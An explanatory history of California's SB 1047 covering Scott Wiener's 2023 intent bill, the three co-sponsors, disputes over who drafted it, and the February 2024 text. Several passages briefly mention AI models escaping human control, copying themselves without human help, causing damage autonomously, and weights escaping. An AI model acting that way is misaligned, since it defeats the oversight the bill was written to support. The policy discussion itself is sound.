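# How California's SB 1047 began: Scott Wiener's 2023 intent bill, its co-sponsors and the Senate vote of May 2024

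## The 2023 outline: SB 294, the Safety in Artificial Intelligence Act

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure, and to guard against the risks they found. The state Senate passed it 32–1 in May 2024. The Assembly passed an amended version that August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* (2024), Senator Scott Wiener's office called the veto a setback for the oversight of large corporations. Wiener had first published the idea a year before the veto in SB 294, an outline of less than three pages.

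Wiener, a Democrat, represented San Francisco in the state Senate. Kelsey Piper, who interviewed him for Vox in July 2024, described him as a legislator known mainly for bills on housing and public safety, whose record had made him a favourite of the technology industry. He had also written technology law where Congress had not. In 2018 he wrote SB 822, California's net neutrality law, which stops internet providers from favouring some online traffic over the rest. He did so after federal regulators had dropped their own rule, as he recounts in *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047*, a podcast interview by Frazier, Wiener and Patja (2024) for the legal site Lawfare.

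In California, a bill's author is the legislator who introduces it and carries it through the Legislature; for both SB 294 and SB 1047, that was Wiener. A co-sponsor is an outside organisation, not a legislator, that formally backs a bill and often helps to write it. SB 1047 had three. An intent bill states what the Legislature means to do, without operative legal text, to draw comment. A bill with full text goes first to one or more policy committees, which judge its substance, then to the appropriations committee, which considers its cost to the state, and then to the floor, where the whole house votes. The second house repeats these steps, and a bill that passes both houses goes to the governor to sign or veto.

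### The dinners of early 2023

Most of what the public knows about how Wiener came to AI safety comes from Wiener. He told Piper that in early 2023 he began talking with AI technologists and startup founders, and that he then "started having a series of salons and dinners" at which some of the bill's ideas took shape. In *Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53*, a later Lawfare podcast by Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener (2025), he said instead that people he trusted, including founders and people at AI labs, had asked him for a conversation about safety, and that he ended up attending the dinners. The guests discussed the technology's promise but worried that too little was happening and that everyone was relying on non-binding pledges from the labs. Cade Metz and Cecilia Kang of The New York Times, in a 2024 story that the NZ Herald reprinted, also describe him as attending rather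 than hosting, along with young researchers, entrepreneurs, activists and "amateur philosophers".

The difference bears on whether the senator went looking for the subject or people already worried about AI brought it to him. The evidence slightly supports the second. But none of these accounts names any guests, and the newspaper version may rest on what Wiener told the reporters.

The date when Wiener began this work is firmer. In August 2024 he told Frazier and colleagues that he had started a year and a half earlier. In February 2024 he told the Semafor editor Albergotti (2024), in *California leads in U.S. efforts to rein in AI*, that his team had spent nearly a year in meetings. Both accounts point to the first months of 2023. The details from his 2025 interview are less reliable. AI companies signed the first of the White House's voluntary safety pledges only in July 2023, so the complaint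 about pledges probably came up in conversations after the first dinners. He also said in that interview that the outline came about six months before SB 1047, but the gap was less than five months.

Another story comes only from Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. He recalls that someone once asked a former girlfriend of his to explain AI risk to a state senator. He says she worked out her pitch in the car on the way to the senator's office and heard a few months later that he had taken it to heart. Alexander gives no date, tells the story secondhand and half as a joke, and acknowledges that the salons also played a part.

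Leading researchers were soon saying in public what Wiener was hearing over dinner. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit whose advocacy affiliate later co-sponsored SB 1047, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The two most-cited AI researchers signed it, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. That month Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told US senators that his company and its competitors needed "incredible scrutiny", according to KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Congress that year that AI could soon help unskilled people mount large biological attacks.

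If Wiener's own dating is right, his interest began before the May statements. But they made his position much easier to defend, because he could show that the people building the technology shared a fear that might otherwise have sounded eccentric. His office made this point in the press release for SB 294, noting that AI's creators, in universities and in companies, were warning everyone else.

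That release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office in September 2023, also contains his favourite argument, a comparison with social media. He said society had let social media spread "without first evaluating the risks and putting guardrails in place", and that repeating the mistake with AI would do far more harm. He told TIME, which broke the news of the bill, that he would have preferred a strong federal law, but that California had a history of acting when Washington moved slowly or not at all. He added that because so much of the industry is in California, the state's rules would have effects worldwide.

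The comparison with social media is imperfect, because lawmakers ignored social media harms that were already visible, while SB 294 dealt largely with harms that future models might cause. Wiener's office replied that, by some analyses, the computation behind the largest AI systems had doubled roughly every 3.4 months for much of a decade. It argued that new abilities could therefore appear suddenly, and that a state that waited for proof of harm would act too late.

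### What the outline proposed

CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, keeps the full September 13, 2023 text of the bill on its page *SB 294*. The bill begins with findings about frontier models, which are AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time. According to these findings, such models might be used for automated cybercrime, mass propaganda or the design of biological weapons. Companies had already released some that showed early versions of dangerous abilities despite guardrails, and even leading experts could not fully predict what later models would do. The last finding is that safety measures should not hand power to a few corporations or stifle innovation.

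The rules outlined in SB 294 would apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The bill gives no number and leaves the choice to later legislation or a public agency. The law firm Akin (2023), in *California Senate Bill 294*, pointed out that Wiener had not defined "frontier" either, so a company just behind the leaders could not have told from the outline whether the rules would cover it. The choice of computation as the measure still mattered, because developers might be asked for evidence before training began. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use by then, whereas nobody can be sure of a model's abilities until the model exists. SB 1047 later set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

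**Testing and response plans.** The outline centres on "responsible scaling", the idea that a developer should set its safety measures in step with the growth of its models. Before training a model with more computation than the largest existing models had used, a company would submit a concrete plan. In it, the company would analyse the dangers from malicious use and accidents, describe its safeguards, and list its tests for early warning signs and how often it ran them. It would also identify any levels of ability that current safeguards could not handle, and explain how the safeguards would have to improve if risks grew. According to Wiener's office, companies would have to state how they would respond to a warning sign, and under what conditions they would consider it dangerous to add unpredictable new abilities to a model. They might have to provide evidence before training, at checkpoints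 during very large runs, and at regular intervals throughout.

None of this sets a limit on acceptable risk. This part of SB 294 would have required a company to have a policy and show it to the state, which makes it closer to a disclosure law than to a safety standard.

The outline gives whoever reviews the plans the power to audit any lab whose analysis is unsatisfactory, but it does not say who the reviewer would be. Wiener admitted to TIME that no state agency could take on the work "tomorrow". He said it would be up to Newsom whether to enlarge an existing agency or create a new one.

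**Liability.** Wiener's office promised "strong liability" for damage from foreseeable safety risks. The bill's text is a little narrower. It covers those who "fail to take appropriate precautions" against malicious use and unintended consequences, so liability requires some fault. It also contemplates shared liability if a developer foreseeably put a powerful system into the hands of a malicious actor without suitable safeguards. Developers might have to retain data so that investigators could determine the model's part in the harm. Wiener left open whether the company or individual members of its staff would be liable, telling TIME, "I don't want to prejudge that." This was perhaps the most consequential gap in SB 294, since the same few lines could have become an ordinary negligence rule or made engineers personally liable.

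**Customer checks.** Commercial cloud companies would have to apply "Know Your Customer" practices, familiar from banking, to any service powerful enough to train the most advanced models. The outline does not explain why, but Wiener (2024), in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, later wrote that the matching clause in SB 1047 was meant to make it harder for malicious actors to get the technology by deception.

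California would set up CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for research into safe and secure AI, drawing on the state's universities and community colleges. According to the press release, smaller developers could use it too. CalCompute was the only part of the outline that offered the industry something, and it addressed the concern in the findings about power concentrating in a few firms.

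The text of SB 294 contains two more elements that are not in the press release. One is information security to protect frontier models from sophisticated hackers, including foreign states. The other is a promise, made in a single sentence with no mechanism, to keep AI from worsening inequality and job losses and to spread its economic benefits widely.

### Filed to draw comment

SB 294 began the year as a housing bill. Cities already had to allow a minimum amount of floor space in housing projects of three to ten units, and Wiener introduced the bill on February 2, 2023 to extend that rule to larger projects. According to the bill history on CalMatters, the Senate suspended its rules on September 13 and Wiener replaced the whole text with the AI outline, which Californian legislators call "gut and amend". The Legislature's working year ended the next day and members would not meet again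 until January 3 (Werner, 2023, *California Bill Calls for AI Regulation and Proposed Research Cloud*), so no committee would hear the outline before then.

Wiener chose the timing deliberately. His office said that an intent bill could not advance at that stage of the year, and that lawmakers file such bills to start a discussion. A single-payer health care bill in the Assembly was taking the same route. Wiener said that publishing an idea as a bill was the best way to draw comment on it. He promised to collect comments through the autumn from researchers, industry, security experts and labour leaders, and to begin moving "a fully developed policy" in January. TIME reported that the plan was to write the specifics into SB 294 itself, with the law taking effect at the start of 2025 at the earliest.

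Wiener released the outline the week after Newsom signed an executive order on AI and the day after a second group of companies signed the White House pledge, according to a San Francisco Chronicle story that Government Technology carried as *California Bill Could Create Agency to Regulate AI*. Newsom's order called for a "measured approach" that would keep California the world's leader in AI. TIME wrote that policymakers who wanted both safety rules and the industry's growth might face a conflict.

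Wiener said that he had consulted widely in industry and academia before publishing, but his office named only one organisation, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI safe. Its founder, Paul Christiano, argued in the release that if labs had clear policies for spotting early signs of dangerous abilities and reacting to them, society could remove most of the risk and keep almost all of the benefit. This reasoning underlies the testing and response plans, but it is a large claim and the release offers no evidence for it. Katja Grace, lead researcher at the research group AI Impacts, said that regulation usually follows harm and that such a delay is "unacceptably dangerous" with advanced AI. The only investor quoted was Roy Bahat, who headed the venture capital firm Bloomberg Beta and had tweeted in favour of more public research money together with "appropriate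 limits". The release quoted no company that built frontier models.

Wiener has given differing accounts of how much comment the outline drew. In 2025 he recalled texting a link to venture capitalists and senior technology people, including some he expected to dislike the idea, and getting almost no response: "you could hear a pin drop". Closer to the events, in February 2024, he told Albergotti that he had discussed the bill with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that before introducing SB 1047 he had made "quite a few changes" in response to people in AI, including some who wanted faster development. Both accounts can be true if the useful comments were on private drafts of the full bill rather than on the outline. He told Frazier and colleagues in 2025 that he had circulated such drafts, some of them to people who later opposed the bill. Each account also suited his purpose at the time, since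 in 2024 he was presenting a new bill as well tested and in 2025 he was answering the charge that he had written it behind closed doors. The outline was public, which counts against that charge regardless of how much comment it drew.

The promised January text never appeared in SB 294. On January 3, 2024, the day the Legislature returned, Wiener replaced the AI outline with a health insurance bill, which would automatically send insurers' refusals of mental health care for young people to independent review. A deadline may have been the reason. Under the state constitution, a bill from the first year of a two-year session must leave its first house by January 31 of the second year, so a full AI bill would have had four weeks to pass the Senate. The insurance bill passed the Senate on January 29 but died in the Assembly's appropriations committee that August. The AI outline had been in SB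 294 for sixteen weeks without a committee vote. Wiener introduced its successor, SB 1047, as a new bill on February 7, 2024.

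## The three co-sponsors and who wrote the bill

When Wiener introduced SB 1047, three outside groups co-sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (the CAIS Action Fund), Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. His office had named none of them in its press release for SB 294 five months earlier. Critics later said that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had really written the bill, and one supporter said that Economic Security California Action had come up with the idea for CalCompute, the bill's public computing cluster.

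### What each group wanted

The CAIS Action Fund is the advocacy affiliate of CAIS, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Nathan Calvin, the fund's senior policy counsel, and Dan Hendrycks, the AI researcher who directs CAIS, spoke for the fund on the bill. Hendrycks also advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In May 2024, Calvin said on an *Emergency Pod* episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the fund began because policymakers, including Wiener, had been sending CAIS inquiries, and CAIS wanted an organisation that could do more direct policy work than a charity can.

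Calvin used GPT-4 daily, disliked needless bureaucracy and called himself very uncertain about AI. He mainly feared that people would use the largest models for biological attacks or severe attacks on critical infrastructure, but he also worried about models escaping human control. He did not think that companies under commercial pressure to release quickly should decide for themselves whether to test their models. He said he also cared about deepfakes, racial bias and the future of work, but that this bill was about catastrophes. In August he told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that the bill would turn the companies' voluntary pledges into law. He added that many people in AI safety wanted stronger measures, such as licences for developers or government testing.

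The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for the April hearing, includes a more urgent version of the same argument from CAIS. CAIS cited METR, a nonprofit that had done early safety tests on some of the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. METR had warned that developers of any model more capable than GPT-4 and Claude now needed to check carefully whether it could copy itself without human help or cause catastrophic harm.

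Encode Justice was a youth organisation that Fortune (2024) described as a movement for "safe and equitable AI". Teenagers had started it, according to Astral Codex Ten, and over four years it had grown to about a thousand young people across every inhabited continent. When Wiener introduced the bill, Sneha Revanur, the group's founder and president, said it would protect her generation and later ones. She also said she was delighted to see "youth input embedded in this landmark bill", but did not say what the input was.

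In its letter to the Senate committee, Encode Justice asked for testing before release, protection against hackers, limits on any dangerous abilities, and monitoring after release. It said that leading companies already did much of this and that small startups would face no new burden. Its position was close to the CAIS Action Fund's, and it mainly contributed a constituency. Later in 2024 it recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to the cause, according to the policy analyst Dean Ball. It now calls itself Encode, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists it under that name as a co-sponsor of Wiener's next AI safety bill.

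Economic Security California Action came from a different part of politics, a national network of progressive groups that campaign on economic power. Its director, Teri Olle, began her career as a lawyer and then worked on toxic chemicals, hunger and gender representation in politics, according to the page for *Will Newsom Veto the AI Safety Bill?*, a podcast episode from September 2024. She focused on concentration in the AI market. The group told the Senate committee that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models, two of the most expensive things an AI company needs. It said the three companies also owned businesses upstream and downstream, so they could give some competitors better prices than others. The group therefore supported the bill's rules requiring transparent pricing and banning price discrimination. It also wanted CalCompute because people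 with good ideas in science or medicine could not afford the computing power to pursue them.

Wiener's office and Economic Security California Action emphasized different parts of the bill in their February 2024 press releases. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development* (2024) opened with safety standards for the developers of the most powerful systems, then turned to CalCompute, the proposed computing cluster. *Landmark CA legislation would create ‘public cloud’ allowing equitable AI access* (2024), from Economic Security California Action, put the cluster in its headline and opening sentence and first mentioned safety testing in a subordinate phrase at the end of the opening paragraph. When the Senate passed the bill in May, the group again put CalCompute directly under the headline (Economic Security California Action, 2024). After the veto, Natalie Foster of the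 Economic Security Project, part of the same network, wrote in CalMatters (2025) that the CalCompute proposal had been "hidden in the bill" while most coverage focused on safety.

The co-sponsors endorsed each other's parts of the bill. Calvin's statement in the February release covers both the most severe risks and access for academic researchers and startups. But the bill's critics gave little sign that one of its three co-sponsors cared mainly about the price of cloud computing.

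### Who drafted the text

Calvin has given much the same account of the drafting at least twice. Wiener published the outline, looked for organisations to help him turn it into detailed legislation, and approached all three groups. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that they then put "technical meat on the bones". He said some legislators defer a great deal to staff and outside helpers, but Wiener was "very deeply in the details". On the earlier podcast, he had said that the co-sponsors gave technical advice while Wiener and his legislative director made the final decisions.

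In July 2024 Brandon Gorrell gave a different account in Pirate Wires, a technology publication critical of the bill, saying that the CAIS Action Fund had written the bill "in all but name". Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, soon applied the same phrase to CAIS and Hendrycks in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* (2024).

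These two articles amount to one piece of evidence, and not a strong one. Ball refers readers to Pirate Wires' earlier reporting for the details, and Gorrell relies largely on what Calvin said on the May podcast, where Ball was also a guest. Gorrell quotes Calvin's statement that Wiener's side made the final call, but sets it aside as possibly a matter of semantics. His other evidence is that Hendrycks plainly understood the bill, since he posted a detailed defence of it shortly after its introduction and testified for it in July. But a close adviser would have understood the bill just as well as a drafter.

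Calvin's account is still consistent with CAIS having done a lot of the drafting. Somebody had to turn an outline of less than three pages into definitions, thresholds and testing duties. CAIS was the only one of the three groups with a technical research staff behind it, so it seems likely that the CAIS Action Fund proposed much of the technical language. Calvin also had a reason to play down its role, because a bill looks better if people think a senator wrote it rather than a lobby group.

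The evidence suggests that Wiener, rather than CAIS, decided what the bill would do. His published outline already included safety testing, a threshold based on computation, liability and checks on cloud customers, and according to Calvin, he approached the co-sponsors only after publishing it. Ball himself reports that CAIS proposed strict rules in early 2024 for models trained with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold in SB 1047. If CAIS had been free to write the bill it wanted, it would presumably have chosen a figure nearer its own, although it may have judged that such a bill could not pass. Wiener also showed later that he could give up parts of the text, telling Frazier and colleagues in August 2024 that he was "not wedded" to the new state office the bill would have created and was open to Anthropic's proposal to remove it.

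Calvin's account is weakest on the date of the first contact. He says that inquiries from policymakers, including Wiener, were part of the reason for founding the Action Fund, but he doesn't say when they began. He later told Pirate Wires that CAIS had created the fund after Wiener "approached us about being a co-sponsor". The editors then settled on a slightly different order, in which Wiener contacted CAIS, CAIS set up the fund, and Wiener asked the fund to co-sponsor. In both versions Wiener approached CAIS. But CAIS could have been advising him informally before September 2023, even though his office named only the Alignment Research Center as a consultant on the outline.

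Even if CAIS did write nearly every line, that would have been ordinary in Sacramento. *Groups as Lawmakers*, by the political scientist Mary Kroeger, describes California's sponsors as outside people or organisations that write legislation and then find a legislator to author it. Between 1993 and 2014, 40% of the bills introduced in California listed such a sponsor, as did more than 60% of those that became law. Sponsors often write the talking points and lead the testimony too, according to KQED's *For California's Powerful, Following the Law Often Means Writing It Yourself*. Ken Cooley, an Assembly member carrying a bill to make the state's climate law friendlier to business, readily told KQED that he had not written it. In a related analysis, KQED found that all but four legislators carried at least one sponsored bill in 2013–14.

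SB 1047 differs from Kroeger's pattern in one respect, because Wiener had an outline before he found the sponsors. The practice is still open to criticism. KQED called it opaque, and Roger Dickinson, a former Assembly member who had carried seven sponsored bills in those two years, admitted that nobody likes to say an outsider wrote the bill. But the same objection applies to a large share of California's laws, and SB 1047's sponsors were public from the day the bill appeared.

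Ball's larger argument is that effective altruists had long-standing influence over Wiener, and that his views on AI were theirs. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many people in it regard AI as a threat to human survival. Ball infers the influence from grants by Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder. Open Philanthropy had given nearly $10 million to CAIS, and Fortune also reported that it funded CAIS. It had also given about $5 million to groups that campaign for more homebuilding, including $500,000 to California YIMBY by the time that group sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills.

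The grants to a housing group are real, but they are weak evidence of who shaped Wiener's opinion of AI, and he was known for housing bills anyway. Ball is more convincing when he says that groups worried about catastrophe were almost the only ones doing AI policy work when legislators first looked for advice. That fits what Wiener has said about his dinners in early 2023. It would mean that he heard one side first and most often, which is a fair criticism of how the bill began, but a much milder one than saying that CAIS wrote it. Ball's article also leaves out Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, and the latter does not fit his account.

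### Hendrycks and Gray Swan

The most damaging charge was Gorrell's argument that Hendrycks could profit from a market that his own organisation had helped to create. Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, which makes tools for testing and securing AI models. The company launched publicly in July 2024, while SB 1047 was before the Assembly. By then the bill required outside audits of the largest models.

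Hendrycks answered that the audits would resemble an accounting firm's. An auditor would check whether a company had done what it said, but would not judge whether its tests were good enough. He said that Gray Swan did not plan to offer such audits and that he took no part in any such work. Gorrell thought this evasive. He pointed out that even if an accounting firm signed off on the audit, the developer would first need test results, and Gray Swan sold a tool that could produce them. He also noted that Hendrycks called himself an adviser while the company's website listed him as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor".

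On July 25 Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict", and stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity. The company said it took no position on SB 1047, would not become a compliance auditor and did not depend on the bill for its business. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, who admires Hendrycks, values the stake at about $20 million. Fortune (2024) recounted the episode in a November report on Hendrycks's ties to Musk.

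Divesting removed any future gain, but Hendrycks had still held the stake while his organisation was promoting the bill, and he would have done better to disclose it before a journalist wrote about it. There is much less evidence that the stake affected the bill's text. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee considered in April 2024 required developers to conduct audits, using third parties "as appropriate", but did not make outside audits compulsory. The committee's analysis raised the possibility of a mandate and quoted a proposal for one from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk. The outside-audit mandate at the centre of the charge was therefore added after the original drafting, and the documented push for it came from outside his organisation. However, the April version did require the new state office to accredit third parties that could certify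 compliance, so a market for such services was foreseeable from early on.

### Where CalCompute came from

Alexander gives a different account of the bill's authorship. He writes that Economic Security California Action, which he calls by the name of its national affiliate, "came up with the idea of CalCompute", and that someone then "apparently" made a deal that combined the group's wish list with that of the AI safety advocates. He attributes his account of the campaign to anonymous supporters of the bill.

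The dates don't support his account, because SB 294 already included CalCompute, under that name, in September 2023. Wiener's office said at the time that CalCompute built on Stanford's proposal for a National Research Cloud, and did not mention Economic Security California Action. If Calvin is right that Wiener approached all three co-sponsors only after publishing the outline, the group cannot have brought the idea when it joined.

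Economic Security California Action might have talked to Wiener earlier. According to the September 2024 podcast page, Olle "had a hand in" CalCompute, which could mean anything from suggesting it to refining it for the full bill. After Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which revived the plan for a public cluster, the group's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) described the law as the end of a multi-year campaign led by Wiener, the group and two other organizations, but gave no starting date. In its February 2024 release, the group called itself a co-sponsor of the bill that would create CalCompute but did not claim to have invented CalCompute, which would be a surprising omission if it had. Most likely, the idea reached Wiener's office from Stanford's proposal, and the group then adopted it and became its most persistent advocate.

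The story of the combined wish lists may still be partly true. The rules on transparent pricing and price discrimination were not in SB 294, and they appeared in SB 1047 after Economic Security California Action had joined. They address the group's complaint about Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the Senate committee quoted the group to explain why the bill needed them. No one has said publicly who proposed the rules, but they are more likely than CalCompute to have come from the group.

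## The bill introduced in February 2024

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024 and announced it the next day. The bill, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), was nineteen pages long and far more detailed than his outline. Its central rule required anyone training one of the largest AI models to take precautions against the model helping to cause a catastrophe, unless they had good grounds for thinking it could not.

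### Which models and which dangers

The rules apply to a "covered model", which in the simplest case means one trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, Wiener estimated that the largest models so far had used about 10^25, a tenth of the threshold. No model on the market met it, but Eric He reported in Politico Pro that one could appear within a year (*As Congress stalls on AI regulation, sweeping California proposal would set benchmark*, 2024). The trend that Wiener's office had cited for SB 294, in which computation doubles every 3.4 months, gives a similar date, since tenfold growth would take about 11 months.

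Wiener told the committee that the average performance of AI models rises predictably with the computation used to train them, but that performance on any single task is harder to predict. Safety tests suggested that existing models did not have the dangerous abilities he had in mind, but the tests showed warning signs that much larger models might. He therefore thought it prudent to begin testing above 10^26 operations.

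A model trained with less computation also counts if its developer could reasonably expect it to do about as well on the benchmarks researchers commonly use to compare models. Without this rule, developers who learned to train more efficiently could build equally powerful models that the bill did not cover. A weaker score on one benchmark does not exempt a model of similar general capability. The drafting is loose, because the words "in 2024" follow the figure 10^26, and a reader could take them to mean that only models trained that year count. The version of March 20 suggests Wiener instead meant that the performance of a 10^26 model from 2024 would remain the standard for comparison in later years.

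*California's SB-1047* (2024), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, called the threshold extremely high. It contrasted the bill with the European Union's AI Act, which puts its heaviest obligations on the riskiest systems, judged by how likely they are to cause harm and how severe that harm would be.

Developers of covered models have to look for a "hazardous capability", which means that the model could make any of these harms significantly easier to cause:

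- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own, through conduct that would be a crime if a human did it
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

A covered model would have no hazardous capability if it gave a would-be attacker no more help than they could get without a covered model, for example from a smaller model or a library. An ability would count even if outside experts had to modify the model to bring it out, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data).

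The co-sponsors had considered a broader bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told Eric He that they had discussed election interference and a right for individuals to sue, but settled on the most serious harms to keep the bill politically reasonable. Eric He also reported that the CAIS Action Fund had the most input into the drafting, and noted that rules for models that did not yet exist might provoke less opposition.

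### A developer's duties, step by step

Before training a model, the developer decides whether it can make a "positive safety determination". To make one, it must be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model will have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. It has to leave a margin for safety and allow for later modifications, such as someone removing the safeguards or connecting the model to other software. If it makes the determination, it sends the state a certificate explaining its reasons, under penalty of perjury.

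The bill offered a shortcut for a model that would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model that already had a positive determination, or than a smaller model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. A developer trying to build the most powerful model yet could not use it. Wiener told the committee that nobody could rule out hazardous capabilities in the next generation of models without testing. By that reasoning, companies at the frontier could rarely have made the determination before training, and most would have had to follow the longer route.

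A developer that has not made the determination may still train the model, but it must first put several protections in place, including cybersecurity suited to the risks, such as theft by sophisticated attackers, and the ability to shut the model down promptly. A full shutdown covers all copies of the model, and all models derived from it, on every computer within the "custody, control, or possession of a person". The definition does not specify whether that person is the developer or anyone who holds a copy, which matters a great deal for a model that the public can download.

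The developer must also write a safety and security protocol and send it to the state. The protocol sets out the tests the developer will run, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, the results that would rule out a hazardous capability, and the conditions that would require a full shutdown. Senior staff must make sure employees follow the protocol, and the developer must review it every year. The developer must not begin training if there is still an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause one of the listed harms.

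The protocol must give reasonable assurance either that the model will not have a hazardous capability or that safeguards will prevent critical harm if it does. A company could therefore train and sell a model that could help with a biological weapon, if its safeguards were good enough to stop people from using it that way. Eric He overstated the bill when he summarised it as prohibiting models with hazardous capabilities.

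After training, the developer tests the finished model. If the results support a positive safety determination, the developer certifies this to the state and includes its methods and results. If they do not, it must add reasonable safeguards before release to prevent people from using the model or versions derived from it to cause critical harm. It must also ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that investigators can trace any such harm to the model and the user responsible. The developer must give reasonable safety requirements to companies that build on the model. If an unreasonable risk remains despite these measures, it must not release the model.

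None of these steps requires a state official's permission, so the system is not a licensing scheme. The developer makes the decisions and can send the state some of the paperwork up to 30 days after release. But the February text does not define "unreasonable risk", the test for both training and release, so a court would probably have had to decide what it meant after a dispute.

As long as a model lacks a positive determination, the developer's chief technology officer or someone more senior must sign a yearly certificate of compliance. It describes the model's hazardous capabilities and assesses the risk that the protocol will not be enough. Developers of all covered models must also report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it. Incidents include the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves), a serious failure of the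 controls on a hazardous capability, and sustained unsafe behaviour that no user requested.

A careless determination does not protect a developer. The determination is unreasonable if the developer overlooks a reasonably foreseeable danger or a weakness in its tests that leads it to the wrong answer. A problem is foreseeable if certain federal, state or independent bodies, or another developer of a comparable model, had already identified it by the time of release. The text does not require the other developer to have published its finding, so in principle a company could be at fault for missing something that only a competitor knew. Unlike the February text, the March 20 version includes a protection for good-faith errors.

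### The new state office, cloud companies and CalCompute

The certificates and incident reports would go to the Frontier Model Division, a new office in the state's Department of Technology. It would publish summaries of the certificates and anonymised incident reports, accredit outside firms to check compliance, and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. It would also advise on when an AI emergency might justify a declaration by the governor. One advisory committee, on open-source models, which anyone may freely use and modify, could recommend tax credits for developers of the smaller ones. Fees from developers would cover the office's costs, but it could spend the money only if the Legislature appropriated it.

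The office's strongest power was to issue guidance, because developers without a positive determination had to implement all "covered guidance". That term also applied to guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and to industry best practices, including the safety measures of companies with comparable models. A precaution that one company adopted voluntarily could become a legal requirement for its competitors.

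The bill also imposes duties on cloud companies that operate a computing cluster, defined as a set of connected machines with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days. Real training runs are slower, and at 40% of the maximum speed the job would take about 29 days. The definition therefore covers clusters that could train a covered model within weeks.

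When a customer uses enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator must record the customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment and internet addresses. It must check this information every year, keep records for seven years and be able to shut the system down in an emergency. Oddly, the operator must also assess whether the customer intends to "deploy" a covered model, although the check applies when the customer uses enough computing power to train one.

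The bill requires both these operators and developers that sell access to covered models to publish uniform prices, and bars them from discriminating unlawfully between customers. The March 20 version lets cluster operators offer free or cheaper access to universities and public bodies, an exception that was not in the February text.

For CalCompute, the Department of Technology would hire consultants, including people from national laboratories and public universities, to plan a publicly owned cloud platform and its staffing. They would study the existing cloud market, estimate costs, and work out which projects should get access. The bill provides no money, and the CalCompute section takes effect only if a later budget funds it, although Wiener's office announced that the bill "invests in" California's AI industry. By comparison, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had proposed a public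 AI cloud with $275 million from the state and $125 million from colleges, according to Eric He.

### Enforcement

Only the Attorney General can sue under the bill, and must do so if there is reasonable cause to believe that someone is violating it. A court can order a developer to stop, to shut a model down or to delete it, and can award damages to people who were harmed. It can also fine the developer up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for a later one.

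The first fine is only 2% of the $500 million in damage that the bill uses to define some critical harms. It looks like a weak deterrent to a large company compared with the possible loss of the model. But the fines would rise with the cost of the model, and the maximum for a first violation would be $100 million for a $1 billion model.

Senator Scott Wiener's office said in its release announcing the bill that the Attorney General could act if a developer's irresponsible behaviour caused severe harm or its negligence posed an imminent threat to public safety. The bill's text gave the Attorney General broader powers than that. It required harm or an imminent threat only for preventive orders, such as an injunction or the deletion of a model, so a developer could have been fined for failing to file a certificate even if its model had hurt nobody.

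Under the bill, a court would hold affiliated companies liable together if they had unreasonably arranged their structure to avoid liability, such as by putting a model into a subsidiary with no money, and this would frustrate recovery of the penalties. Employees could report violations to the Attorney General without retaliation, and developers had to inform everyone working on covered models of that right.

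### What had changed since SB 294

Most of the outline survived in some form, but Wiener had answered many of the questions it left open.

| Subject | SB 294, September 2023 | SB 1047, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Computation, with no number | 10^26 operations, or similar performance |
| Timing of safety checks | Before training, at checkpoints during very large runs, and regularly | Before and after training, with yearly certificates |
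| Limit on risk | None | No training or release if an "unreasonable risk" remains |
| Reviewer | Unnamed, with power to audit | Frontier Model Division, with no audit power of its own |
| Liability | For failing to take appropriate precautions; details open | Suits by the Attorney General, with capped fines |
| Cloud customers | "Know Your Customer" checks | Specific records, kept for seven years |
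| CalCompute | A public research cluster | The same, if a budget funds it |
| Jobs and inequality | A general promise | No provision |
| Shutdown, whistleblowers, prices | No provision | New duties |

The most important addition was the limit on risk, however vague. Wiener also replaced the outline's undefined "frontier" with a defined term, "covered model".

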